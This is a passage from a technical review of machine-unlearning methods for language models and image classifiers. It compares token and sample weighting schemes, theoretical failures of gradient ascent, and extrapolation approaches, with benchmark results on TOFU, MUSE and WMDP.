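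With β = 1 this is p, the same as WGA. With β = 2 it is nearly flat for confident tokens and drops steeply around p = 0.5, from 1.98 at p = 0.9 to 0.02 at p = 0.1. Yang, Zhong and colleagues also argue that NPO penalises answers too weakly where the original model was most confident. Their claim does not hold at the start of a run, when NPO gives every answer the same weight.

If the training code treats p^β as a fixed multiplier at each step, the push on an unlikely token fades but never reverses. Yüce and colleagues instead make the weight part of the loss, p^β log p, and differentiate the whole expression. The push on the logit is then

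p^β (1 + β log p)(1 − p)

which changes sign at p = e^(−1/β). Below that point, the loss raises the probability again. This gives ascent the stopping point it otherwise lacks, at 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.14 for β = 0.5. But the target is the same for every token. A retrained model might predict a comma with a probability of 0.95 and a digit of an author's birth year with a probability of 0.10, and no single β suits both.

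### Weighting by what remains or by what matters

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of weighting tokens. Saturation weighting gives more weight to tokens the model has not yet forgotten, and importance weighting gives more weight to tokens that carry the meaning of the answer.

To test importance directly, they labelled every token in TOFU by hand as important or unimportant. Four team members reviewed each item, and a label counted if at least half agreed. In the main tests, important tokens had a fixed weight of 0.7 and the rest 0.3. The saturation weight was p / (p + 1), which changes during the run and never exceeds 0.5.

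The important tokens tended to have low probabilities, as expected, since names and dates are harder to predict than function words. Importance weighting therefore emphasises unlikely tokens, whereas saturation weighting emphasises likely ones. Yang and colleagues examined NPO and SimNPO in the same way and found that both behaved mainly like saturation weighting.

The paper is inconsistent about which principle did better on which task. Its text says that saturation preserved more of the retained answers and importance removed more of the forgotten ones. The extraction strengths for forgetting 1% of TOFU have it the other way round:

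| | Phi-1.5: retained / forgotten | LLaMA-2 7B: retained / forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 / 0.045 | 0.408 / 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 / 0.006 | 0.386 / 0.057 |
| Product of the two | 0.171 / 0.033 | 0.428 / 0.065 |

Multiplying the two weights preserved the retained answers best on both models, with forgetting between the other two. Yang and colleagues used this idea in a method that needs no labels, SatImp, whose weight is

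p^β₁ × (1 − p)^β₂

With the settings used for TOFU, β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, the weight peaks at p = 0.83 and is close to zero for tokens that are almost certain or unlikely.

They also varied how sharply the weights differ. Sharper weights preserved more of the retained answers but forgot less. Less ascent overall would do the same, so an equal weight that shrinks during the run might have worked as well. Another experiment tests this by averaging the saturation weights over a whole batch, so that every token in it had the same weight and only the total strength changed. Retention improved, but forgetting suffered much more than with separate token weights. Averaging over a whole answer hurt forgetting similarly. So the benefit does not come only from a weaker update, at least for Phi-1.5 and forgetting 1% of TOFU.

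Yang and colleagues compared hard and soft weighting more directly than Qiao and colleagues did in any of their classifier experiments. The hard methods selected a fraction of the tokens in each answer and ignored the rest, choosing the least likely tokens, the most likely ones or a random group. All three could improve on equal treatment, but none did as well as fractional weights. The test concerns deletion and tokens, so it supports soft weights as a way to limit damage but gives no evidence about bias.

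### Forgetting more than a retrained model would

When 10% of TOFU had to be forgotten, with a retain term in every method, Yang and colleagues obtained these results on LLaMA-2 7B:

| | Extraction strength: retained / forgotten | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 / 0.861 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.635 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.210 / 0.000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.520 |
| NPO | 0.642 / 0.095 | 0.016 | 0.614 |
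| SimNPO | 0.601 / 0.170 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.607 |
| WGA | 0.647 / 0.003 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.630 |
| SatImp | 0.667 / 0.015 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.632 |

WGA and SatImp score best on extraction strength and on model utility, TOFU's combined score for the abilities a model should keep. On forget quality, their unlearned models are about as far from the retrained model as the original model was. The difference is probably in the other direction, because they reproduce almost nothing of the forgotten answers.

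Yang and colleagues consider forget quality a less meaningful measure and say a method that forgets more than the retrained model exceeds the gold standard. This view is defensible if the forgotten text is dangerous or should never appear. But if a person has asked for their data to be deleted, the same result is over-unlearning, and NPO comes closest to the goal.

Strong forgetting did more harm to the model's other knowledge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where the regularisation used only forget data. SatImp reduced biology accuracy from 64.6% to 24.7%, about the rate of random guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 32.0%. Gradient ascent reduced MMLU accuracy to 24.7%, so SatImp prevented only a small part of this loss. NPO kept MMLU accuracy at 56.1% but left biology accuracy at 52.6%.

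### Common facts and rare facts

A token's probability only indirectly shows how strongly a model has learned a fact. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) looks at how often the fact appeared in pre-training and criticises existing methods for treating all forget data alike. In its experiments, every unlearning method worked better on biographies that appeared rarely in pre-training than on those that appeared often. How successful a method looked also depended on the type of test, more so in larger models, which kept more of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

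These findings suggest giving common facts more weight, but whether that is right depends on what the user wants to remove. If a company wants its model to lose a fact altogether, a common fact needs more weight. If it wants to delete a few documents that mention the fact, thousands of others may still be in the retain set. A model retrained without the deleted documents would then know the fact nearly as well as before, and extra weight would make unlearning overshoot. TOFU is poorly suited to testing this because its authors are invented and appear only in the fine-tuning data.

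Frequency counts are often unavailable. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes estimating each sample's difficulty from the model itself, by slightly perturbing the parameters and measuring how much the output on that sample changes. A small change is taken to mean that the sample is hard to unlearn. This resembles the sharpness measure in CUPID, where ascent also affected the sharpest images most readily.

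### Choosing which tokens to forget

In the sentence "She was born in Lisbon in 1961", only "Lisbon" and "1961" reveal anything about the person. The other words are ordinary English that a retrained model would predict just as well. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the destructive effect of some unlearning methods to penalising all tokens alike, including common words that the model needs for other text.

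Several methods therefore try to identify the informative tokens. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many possible tokens. For example, entropy is higher after "She was born in", which many cities could follow, than after "She was born", where "in" is a likely next word. Informative tokens tend to have higher entropy, so the method gives high-entropy tokens more weight.

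Yüce and colleagues define an informative token by its conflict with the retain set. To calculate a token's conflict, take the lowest sum of the retain loss and that token's forget loss that any one setting of the parameters could reach, then subtract the minimum each loss could reach separately. The conflict should be large for "in" and close to zero for "Lisbon", because a model can stop linking this person to the city without getting worse at anything else.

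They prove that choosing the tokens and the model's parameters jointly selects only informative tokens if those tokens have almost no conflict even when the model forgets them all together, and every other token has clearly more. The user sets the share of tokens to select, and the result holds if this share is no larger than the true share of informative tokens. The proof also needs a forget loss with a lower limit, which plain ascent does not have.

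Measuring the conflict exactly would take a separate optimisation for every token, so alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU) instead learns a score for each token from the model's internal representation of it. Scores range from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. ATWU then alternates between two updates. The first trains the model on the retain loss and the weighted forget loss, with the scores fixed. The second raises the scores of tokens whose forget loss is already low, with the model fixed. These are mostly tokens that the model could forget despite the retain loss. Extra terms keep the average score near the chosen share and push each score towards 0 or 1, so the weights start soft and move towards a hard selection of tokens.

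On TOFU, the learned scores ranked a randomly chosen informative token above a randomly chosen structural one 75% of the time. Entropy and the importance score did so 67% to 68% of the time, and the saturation score only 33%. The saturation score did worse than chance because the most predictable tokens are usually the least informative, so WGA puts its largest weights mostly on uninformative tokens.

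It nevertheless worked better than several methods that identify informative tokens more accurately. Yüce and colleagues combined different token scores with different losses to separate the effect of the choice of tokens from that of the form of the loss. They used Llama-3.2-1B, again with 10% of TOFU as the forget set, and a language model judged the answers to several paraphrases of each question. The forgetting score is the percentage reduction in the worst-case result on the forget set, the damage score is the percentage lost on the retain set, and the net score is the forgetting score minus the damage score.

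| Tokens to forget | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | Plain ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Reference labels | p^β log p | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| All | WGA | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| ATWU scores | Plain ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU scores | p^β log p | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| ATWU scores | p^β log p, with β multiplied by the score | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

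Plain ascent with correct labels did no better than WGA on all tokens. The labels stop ascent from damaging function words directly, but they do not stop it from lowering the probability of "Lisbon" far more than forgetting requires, which can harm anything else that shares the same parameters. Combining the labels with the bounded loss more than doubled the net score. Each figure comes from one run, so the two-point difference between labelled ascent and WGA means little, but the gain from the combination is large.

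On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, ATWU had a net score of 91.7, compared with 85.9 for representation misdirection, 75.6 for SatImp, 62.8 for SimNPO, 62.1 for WGA, 43.0 for NPO and 22.4 for gradient difference. The ranking changed when Phi-3-Mini was trained to forget ten real people on another benchmark, RWKU. ATWU was still first, with 58.7, but gradient difference scored 45.2, well above SimNPO's 22.1 and NPO's 8.5, so equal weights are not always the worst choice. NPO forgot much less than gradient difference in this test and did slightly more damage to retained answers.

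ATWU's definition of what to forget also has a drawback for deletion. It targets tokens that the model can suppress without harming the retain set, but a retrained model would not necessarily give those tokens low probability. The scores also depend on the forget set, so small forget sets may provide too little information, and the gains were weaker on TOFU's smallest splits.

### Fading weights and relearning

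A weight that shrinks as the model forgets a text protects the model from collapse, but Yin and colleagues argue that this kind of protection can leave the forgetting shallow. They used fourteen methods to make three sizes of Llama 3 forget 10% of TOFU, then measured the margin by which each model still favoured the forgotten answers. In 41 of the 42 cases, the margin stayed above that of the retrained model. The exception was gradient difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the margin fell below the retrained model's only because the method ruined the model's general abilities.

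Where a method stopped also predicted how easily the model relearned the answers during later fine-tuning. The WGA calculation above shows how a shrinking weight could lead to this. Lowering a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 13 units of ascent, and lowering it to 0.01 takes another 95. A run of ordinary length may therefore end with the token too unlikely to ever appear in an answer but still far more likely than in a retrained model.

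This appears to conflict with the poor forget quality of WGA and SatImp, which suggests too much forgetting. But the two experiments used different models and measures, and a method can also forget some answers too much and others too little. Its average margin can then be above the retrained model's even though some answers are far below their targets. The same was true of average loss in the image classifiers.

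How far the parameters move may not be the only factor in resisting relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two pruning methods, which unlearn by removing some of a model's weights. One resisted relearning better even when both removed the same share of weights, changed the parameters by nearly the same amount or left the model equally useful. The paper attributes the advantage to where the changes were made. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LACUNA*. They trained models to store invented people's personal data in known parameters, then applied leading unlearning methods. The models' outputs suggested strong forgetting, but the methods mostly missed those parameters, and attacks could recover the data. A simple gradient-based method that changed the right parameters erased the data much more robustly. Better token weights would not by themselves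 direct the update to the parameters that store the data.

Standard tests can miss such remaining knowledge. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which unlearning looked less effective under reworded questions and strategic prompts than on the usual benchmarks. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning* found that emphasising keywords in a prompt could revive knowledge after gentler unlearning, while methods strong enough to prevent this tended to damage the whole model.

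### None of these weights detects a reversed bias

These experiments measure forgetting, general ability and sometimes privacy or relearning. They do not measure the direction of a bias, so they cannot show whether a weighting scheme prevents the bias from reversing.

NPO's weight suggests that fading alone would not prevent overshoot. Take the pair from the StereoSet example whose log-probability difference was +4, and suppose that NPO lowers the stereotype's probability while the anti-stereotype's stays the same. The pair becomes neutral when the stereotype's log-probability has fallen by 4, but with β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.80 at that point. The weight does not drop below 0.5 until the fall reaches 11, when the model gives the anti-stereotype about 1,000 times the probability of the stereotype. A pair that started at +0.5 would still have a weight of 0.975 when it became neutral.

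A larger β would slow the update sooner, but how far the stereotyped word's probability must fall to reach neutral differs from pair to pair. WGA and SatImp have the same limitation because their weights depend only on that probability. A loss can stop at neutral only if it compares the stereotyped word's probability with the anti-stereotype's, as the loss in *BiasEdit* does.

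## Logistic and linear models: where gradient ascent moves away from retraining

Sample-dependent weights change how strongly gradient ascent acts on each forget sample. They can help only if ascent moves the model closer to the intended result. In some models simple enough to solve exactly, it does not, so ascent itself is a problem in addition to equal weighting.

### Random forget sets

*Ascent Fails to Forget* attributes many of the failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. The dependence is easiest to see when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The forget and test sets then come from the same distribution, so a retrained model should do about equally well on both. The paper proves that the probability of a difference of ε or more is at most

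2 × e^(−2mε²)

where m is the number of forget samples. With 1,000 random images, a difference of five percentage points or more has a probability of at most 1.3%. With ten images, the bound for the same difference is above 1 and rules nothing out.

Unlearning should remove the advantage that the original model gained on the forget images by training on them, so forget accuracy should not fall below test accuracy. To push it lower, ascent has to remove knowledge that the forget images share with other images, such as what a cat looks like, and test accuracy falls too.

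The paper calls this harm inevitable, but its proof covers only the retrained model. A flexible network might learn to misclassify exactly the forget images without lowering test accuracy, though this would still not count as deletion.

Unequal weights can avoid this problem if they stop the gradient ascent once forget accuracy reaches test accuracy. FaLW attempts something similar by comparing each forget image with unseen images of its class. The paper exempts influence-function methods from its criticism because they are not designed to worsen performance on the forget set.

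### The logistic-regression theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. For a sample with label y (+1 or −1) and score s, the theorem replaces the logistic loss with e^(−ys), which is easier to solve.

The theorem assumes that the data fall into groups, each on its own coordinate, so samples from different groups share no features. A sample's feature value times its label equals 1, so all samples on a coordinate have the same loss, e^(−w), where w is the coordinate's weight. Forgetting some of these samples and keeping others is an extreme case of dependence between the forget and retain sets.

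For one coordinate, let d, r and f be the shares of the full training set, the retain set and the forget set that lie on it. Ascent combined with descent minimises the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, plus the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation of the form w = c e^(−w), whose solution is the Lambert function W(c). In terms of the shares, the paper's closed forms are:

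original weight = W(d / λ)

retrained weight = W(r / λ)

weight after ascent with descent = W((r − f) / λ)

The theorem applies when r × m / (n + m) ≤ f ≤ r, where n is the number of training samples and m is the number of those in the forget set. The original weight then lies between the retrained weight and the unlearned weight. From the first step, ascent with descent moves the weight away from the retrained value, so stopping early does not help.

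### A numerical check

Suppose there are 1,000 samples, 100 of them in the forget set, and λ = 0.1. Suppose also that half of the 900 retain samples lie on the coordinate, so r = 0.5. The theorem then applies if between 5 and 50 of the forget samples lie on that coordinate.

| Forget samples on the coordinate | Original weight | Retrained weight | Ascent with descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.270 | 1.327 | 1.304 |
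| 20 | 1.292 | 1.327 | 1.050 |
| 50 | 1.327 | 1.327 | 0 |
| 80 | 1.360 | 1.327 | falls without limit |

With 20 forget samples, retraining raises the weight slightly while ascent with descent lowers it, as the theorem predicts. Ascent with descent ends about eight times as far from the retrained weight as the original was. With 50 forget samples, the original weight already equals the retrained one, so any ascent does harm. The harm grows as the penalty shrinks. With λ = 0.001, the retrained weight would be 4.67, and ascent would still end at zero.

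The other two rows fall outside the theorem's range. With 2 forget samples, ascent with descent improves on the original. With 80, it starts in the right direction but overshoots the retrained weight and never stops.

In the second row, the retrained model has a higher weight than the original, so it fits the 20 forgotten samples better. The weight rises because removing all 100 forget samples raises the coordinate's share of the data from 47% to 50%, while the penalty stays fixed relative to the average loss. If the penalty were fixed relative to the total loss, the retrained weight would be 1.267, below the original 1.292, and ascent would start in the right direction here too. The wrong initial direction in the theorem therefore depends on how the penalty scales with the amount of data.

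The theorem also describes one coordinate at a time. The rows with 20 and 80 forget samples could be the two coordinates of a single data set, since together they account for all 1,000 samples. Ascent with descent then moves the first weight away from its retrained value and the second toward its retrained value. With small steps, the model's overall distance from the retrained one falls by about 14% before it grows. Early stopping can therefore help a little in this case, although it can't on the first coordinate alone.

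The paper extends its analysis to forget and retain samples that overlap only partly. It has no exact solution for that case, but its bounds give a range of forget-set sizes in which gradient ascent moves both affected coordinates away from their retrained values.

### What unequal weights could change

The paper proves its theorem for equal weights, but its formulas extend to unequal ones. Retraining minimises the retain loss and the penalty, so the descent term already leaves out the forget samples, and the ascent term removes them a second time. All samples on a coordinate have the same gradient, so only the sum of their weights matters. At convergence, the solution matches retraining only if that sum is zero.

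Unequal sample weights can still help a run that stops early. In the two-coordinate example, a user could apply ascent only to the 80 forget samples on the second coordinate and stop when that coordinate's weight reaches 1.327. Descent on the retain set would raise the first coordinate's weight to 1.327 without ascent. But choosing the sample weights requires knowing which way retraining would move each coordinate, which is much the same information as a separate target for each sample.

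A second example in the paper shows that ascent can leave a model in a state that later fine-tuning cannot repair. A small nonlinear classifier with two parameters sees 14 samples at four positions:

| Position | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The best solution misclassifies only the sample at position 3. A model retrained without two of the samples at position 4 would keep the same decision boundary and classify 11 of the remaining 12 samples correctly. Under ascent with descent, the two forget samples cancel the two retained samples at position 4, so training no longer favors classifying that position correctly. The model moves to a boundary that misclassifies those two retained samples and classifies the other ten correctly. This boundary is a local minimum, so fine-tuning on the retain set may not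 move the model away from it.

The paper argues that a smaller ascent step would fix this example, but that for any fixed ratio of ascent to descent, another forget set would cause the same failure. With ascent steps twice as large, for instance, forgetting one sample at position 4 is enough. This argument does not cover weights that the user calculates after seeing the forget set. In the original example, with an ascent weight below one half, position 4 would still outweigh the single sample at position 3, and by the paper's counting argument the correct boundary would remain the best.

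### Experiments on image classifiers

To test neural networks, the researchers trained ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the nine forget sets from Georgiev and colleagues. They tried 35 settings of gradient ascent and 48 of ascent followed by descent, with 100 models for each, and published the KLoM scores for every setting, not only the best.

Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or badly damaged it. No setting showed any sign of unlearning on the most influential images. When the forget set was random images, some runs of pure ascent brought the model closer to a retrained one on those images but made it much worse elsewhere. Ascent followed by descent sometimes worked on another group of similar images, removing 0.2% of the data with about a quarter of the compute that retraining takes.

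Some runs on ten random images appeared to succeed. The paper calls this an illusion, because a large enough search will find a good run by chance, and the user can identify it only by comparing it with retrained models. A method can also seem to succeed while barely changing the model on an easy data set such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the original and retrained models make very similar predictions.

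These results agree with the theory but do not establish that dependence between the forget and retain sets caused the failures, because the forget sets also differ in size and in how strongly their images influence the model. The researchers propose measuring how much the forget and retain sets influence each other and testing whether unlearning gets worse as that influence grows, but they leave this to future work. They also did not vary the weights of individual images.

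### Damage to similar retained samples

Dependence between the two sets also determines where the damage falls. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, study the deletion of one sample from a linear regression. Each ascent step changes the parameters in the direction of the deleted sample's features, x_f, so it changes the prediction for a retained sample x_q in proportion to their dot product. After T steps of size η, the retained sample's expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

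noise variance × (x_q · x_f)² × [((1 + 2η|x_f|²)^T − 1) / |x_f|²]²

The approximation leaves out terms that shrink as the data set grows. The noise variance is roughly the squared error that a retained sample would have after retraining. The final factor is the same for every retained sample, so the differences between them come only from their overlap with the deleted sample.

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and η = 0.05. The dot product is then the cosine similarity, and each step multiplies the error on the deleted sample by 1.1. The excess error on two retained samples, in multiples of the noise variance, is:

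| Steps | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 26.6 | 0.33 |

The similar sample always has 81 times as much excess error as the dissimilar one. A smaller weight on the deleted sample acts like a smaller step size, so it reduces both errors but leaves their ratio nearly unchanged. With several deleted samples, unequal weights could shift excess error from the neighbours of one to the neighbours of another, but the proof covers only one deleted sample.

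A small weight may still be right for the deleted sample itself. In ordinary linear regression with 10 features and 1,000 samples, deleting a typical sample raises the model's error on it by about 1%. A single step in the example above raises the error by 10%.

Dolgova and Stich found similar damage in an image classifier. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and deleted half of the images of couches. Accuracy, averaged over five runs, was:

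| | Forgotten couches | Retained couches | Couches in test set | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 98.6% |
| Local teacher | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 99.4% |

After gradient ascent, the model was slightly less accurate on the retained couch images than on the deleted ones. Its accuracy was still too high on the deleted couches and far too low on the retained ones. More ascent would probably have lowered accuracy on the retained couches further, and less would have left accuracy on the deleted ones even higher. Overall retain accuracy shows little of this damage because couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images. They account for roughly one in eight of the additional errors, so the damage was most concentrated among couches but also affected other images.

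The local teacher in the last row is Dolgova and Stich's remedy. They train a small network on the retained images most similar to the forget set, and use its predictions as separate targets for the forgotten images. The full model then learns these targets while training on the retain set. When they trained the teacher on random retained images instead, the full model's accuracy on the forgotten couches fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained model's 47.4%. The local-teacher method took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining and 2 for gradient ascent.

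Unlearning still needs good targets for the forget set, even with training on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that when a logistic model learns random labels on the forget set, full training on the retain set can restore the retrained model's predictions for retained samples, but not for new samples that resemble the forgotten ones. They do not prove the same for gradient ascent.

### When the model already fits all its data

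Large networks can often fit every training sample. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) argue in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that loss gradients are then of little use for unlearning. If every prediction exactly matches its label and an exact match minimizes the loss, every sample's loss gradient is zero. They prove that in that case an update made from forget and retain gradients leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds.

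Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on two samples. The retained sample has features (1, 0) and a target of 1, and the forget sample has features (1, 1) and a target of 3. The weights (1, 2) fit both exactly, so both gradients are zero. Because these weights fit the retained sample before any unlearning, a low retain loss does not show that the model has forgotten anything. Block and colleagues therefore define successful unlearning as reaching the simplest model that fits the retain set. If "simplest" means having the smallest weights, that model has weights (1, 0) and predicts 1 for the forget sample instead of 3.

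This theorem also holds with unequal weights, since any weighted sum of zero gradients is zero. Influence estimates use the same gradients, so soft weighting would have no information for setting its weights. However, Qiao and colleagues' convexity assumptions exclude models in which these gradients are zero.

The theorem describes a single update from a perfect fit, but practical models rarely start there. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit, so even a confident classifier has small gradients. Once the model has moved a little, ascent amplifies whatever error is present, so its direction depends on a tiny error unrelated to what retraining would change. In the two-weight example, ascent would raise a prediction of 3.01 for the forget sample, away from the retrained prediction of 1, but would lower a prediction of 2.99 towards it.

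Block and colleagues' experiments show this divergence. They trained a small network on points from a sine curve, together with forget points that all had the value 1.5. They then measured the largest distance between the unlearned model's predictions and the sine curve. The figures are medians of 20 trials:

| Passes | Gradient ascent | Ascent with descent | Descent on retain set | MinNorm-OG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
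| 10 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.38 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 2.29 | 1.58 | 0.84 |

The paper's own method, MinNorm-OG, shrinks the model's weights in directions that, to a first approximation, do not change its predictions on retained samples, and alternates this with descent on the retain set. In the two-weight example, it would keep the first weight at 1 and shrink the second towards 0. It does not use the forget samples, so it does not have to weight them.

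Ascent combined with descent did better in another of their tests. The model had to tell 0s from 1s in coloured images. Colour always matched the digit in the retain set but not in the forget set, so a retrained model would rely on colour. After ten passes, ascent with descent and MinNorm-OG had both switched completely to colour in the median trial, while gradient ascent alone stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. So loss gradients can still be useful in practice, at least when descent on the retain set leads towards the right solution.

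### Memorising first, then moving the opposite way

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, replace ascent with a method they call model extrapolation. They first train a copy of the language model to remember the forget set better, using ordinary gradient descent. A KL term keeps the copy's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. They then move the original parameters in the opposite direction:

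new model = original model + s × (original model − memorising copy)

The strength s controls how far the model moves. Dige and colleagues had used a similar subtraction without a retain term to reduce bias. Huang and colleagues prove that the memorising copy converges without collapsing, but their proof does not cover the extrapolated model.

They tested the method on the news articles in MUSE with Llama-2 7B. As before, the privacy score should be near zero:

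| | Forgotten text | Forgotten facts | Retained facts | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| s = 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | −93.1 |
| s = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| s = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| s = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| s = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

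Extrapolation preserved the retained facts far better than gradient ascent did. Huang and colleagues count lower scores on the forgotten material as better and use s = 4 by default. For deletion, s = 4 over-unlearns, because the model can answer almost none of the questions that a retrained model could still answer. No single strength matches retraining on every measure. The score for forgotten facts passes the retrained value between s = 0.5 and 1, the score for forgotten text between 1 and 2, and the privacy score between 4 and 8.

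On TOFU, forget quality with the same model was 0.014 for gradient ascent, 0.027 for ascent with a retain term, 0.054 for preference optimisation and 0.063 for extrapolation with strength s = 4. Averaging the extrapolated model with earlier versions during training raised forget quality to 0.068, still far below the score of 1 for a perfect match. Doubling s to 8 cut it to 0.032, so extrapolation also needs a well-chosen stopping point.

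### Does extrapolation treat forget samples alike?

The memorisation loss averages over the forget set with equal weights. After one small step with s = 1 and no KL term, extrapolation is identical to a step of gradient ascent, because it reverses a descent step. In Huang and colleagues' ablation, extrapolation without the KL term scored almost the same as gradient ascent. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the correct answers on the forget set was 0.43 for extrapolation and 0.42 for ascent. On the retain set, it was 0.86 for extrapolation and 0.85 for ascent.

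Over a longer run, the two methods differ. Descent slows down as the model fits a sample, which limits how far the memorising copy moves on it. The first section's samples start with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99. If their logits move independently and change linearly with the parameters, ten units of plain ascent lower them by 8.8 and 0.11, while ten units of memorisation, reversed with s = 1, lower them by 2.0 and 0.10. The less certain sample moves about 83 times as far as the confident one under plain ascent, and about 21 times as far under extrapolation. Extrapolation therefore reduces the imbalance, but it doesn't give either sample its own target. A larger s multiplies both changes and leaves their ratio the same.

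Huang and colleagues also tried a memorisation loss based on NPO. Its weights start equal and rise towards 2 as the model memorises a sample, so they can differ between samples. But they measure how much better the copy has learned a sample, which does not show what a retrained model would predict.

Extrapolation also moves the model in much the same direction as ascent. Huang and colleagues found that the memorising copy had moved in almost exactly the opposite direction to a model unlearned with NPO, so the extrapolated model had moved in nearly the same direction as the NPO model. In the logistic-regression example with 20 forget samples on the coordinate, memorising those samples would raise the weight above 1.292. Extrapolation would therefore lower it below 1.292, whereas retraining raises it to 1.327.
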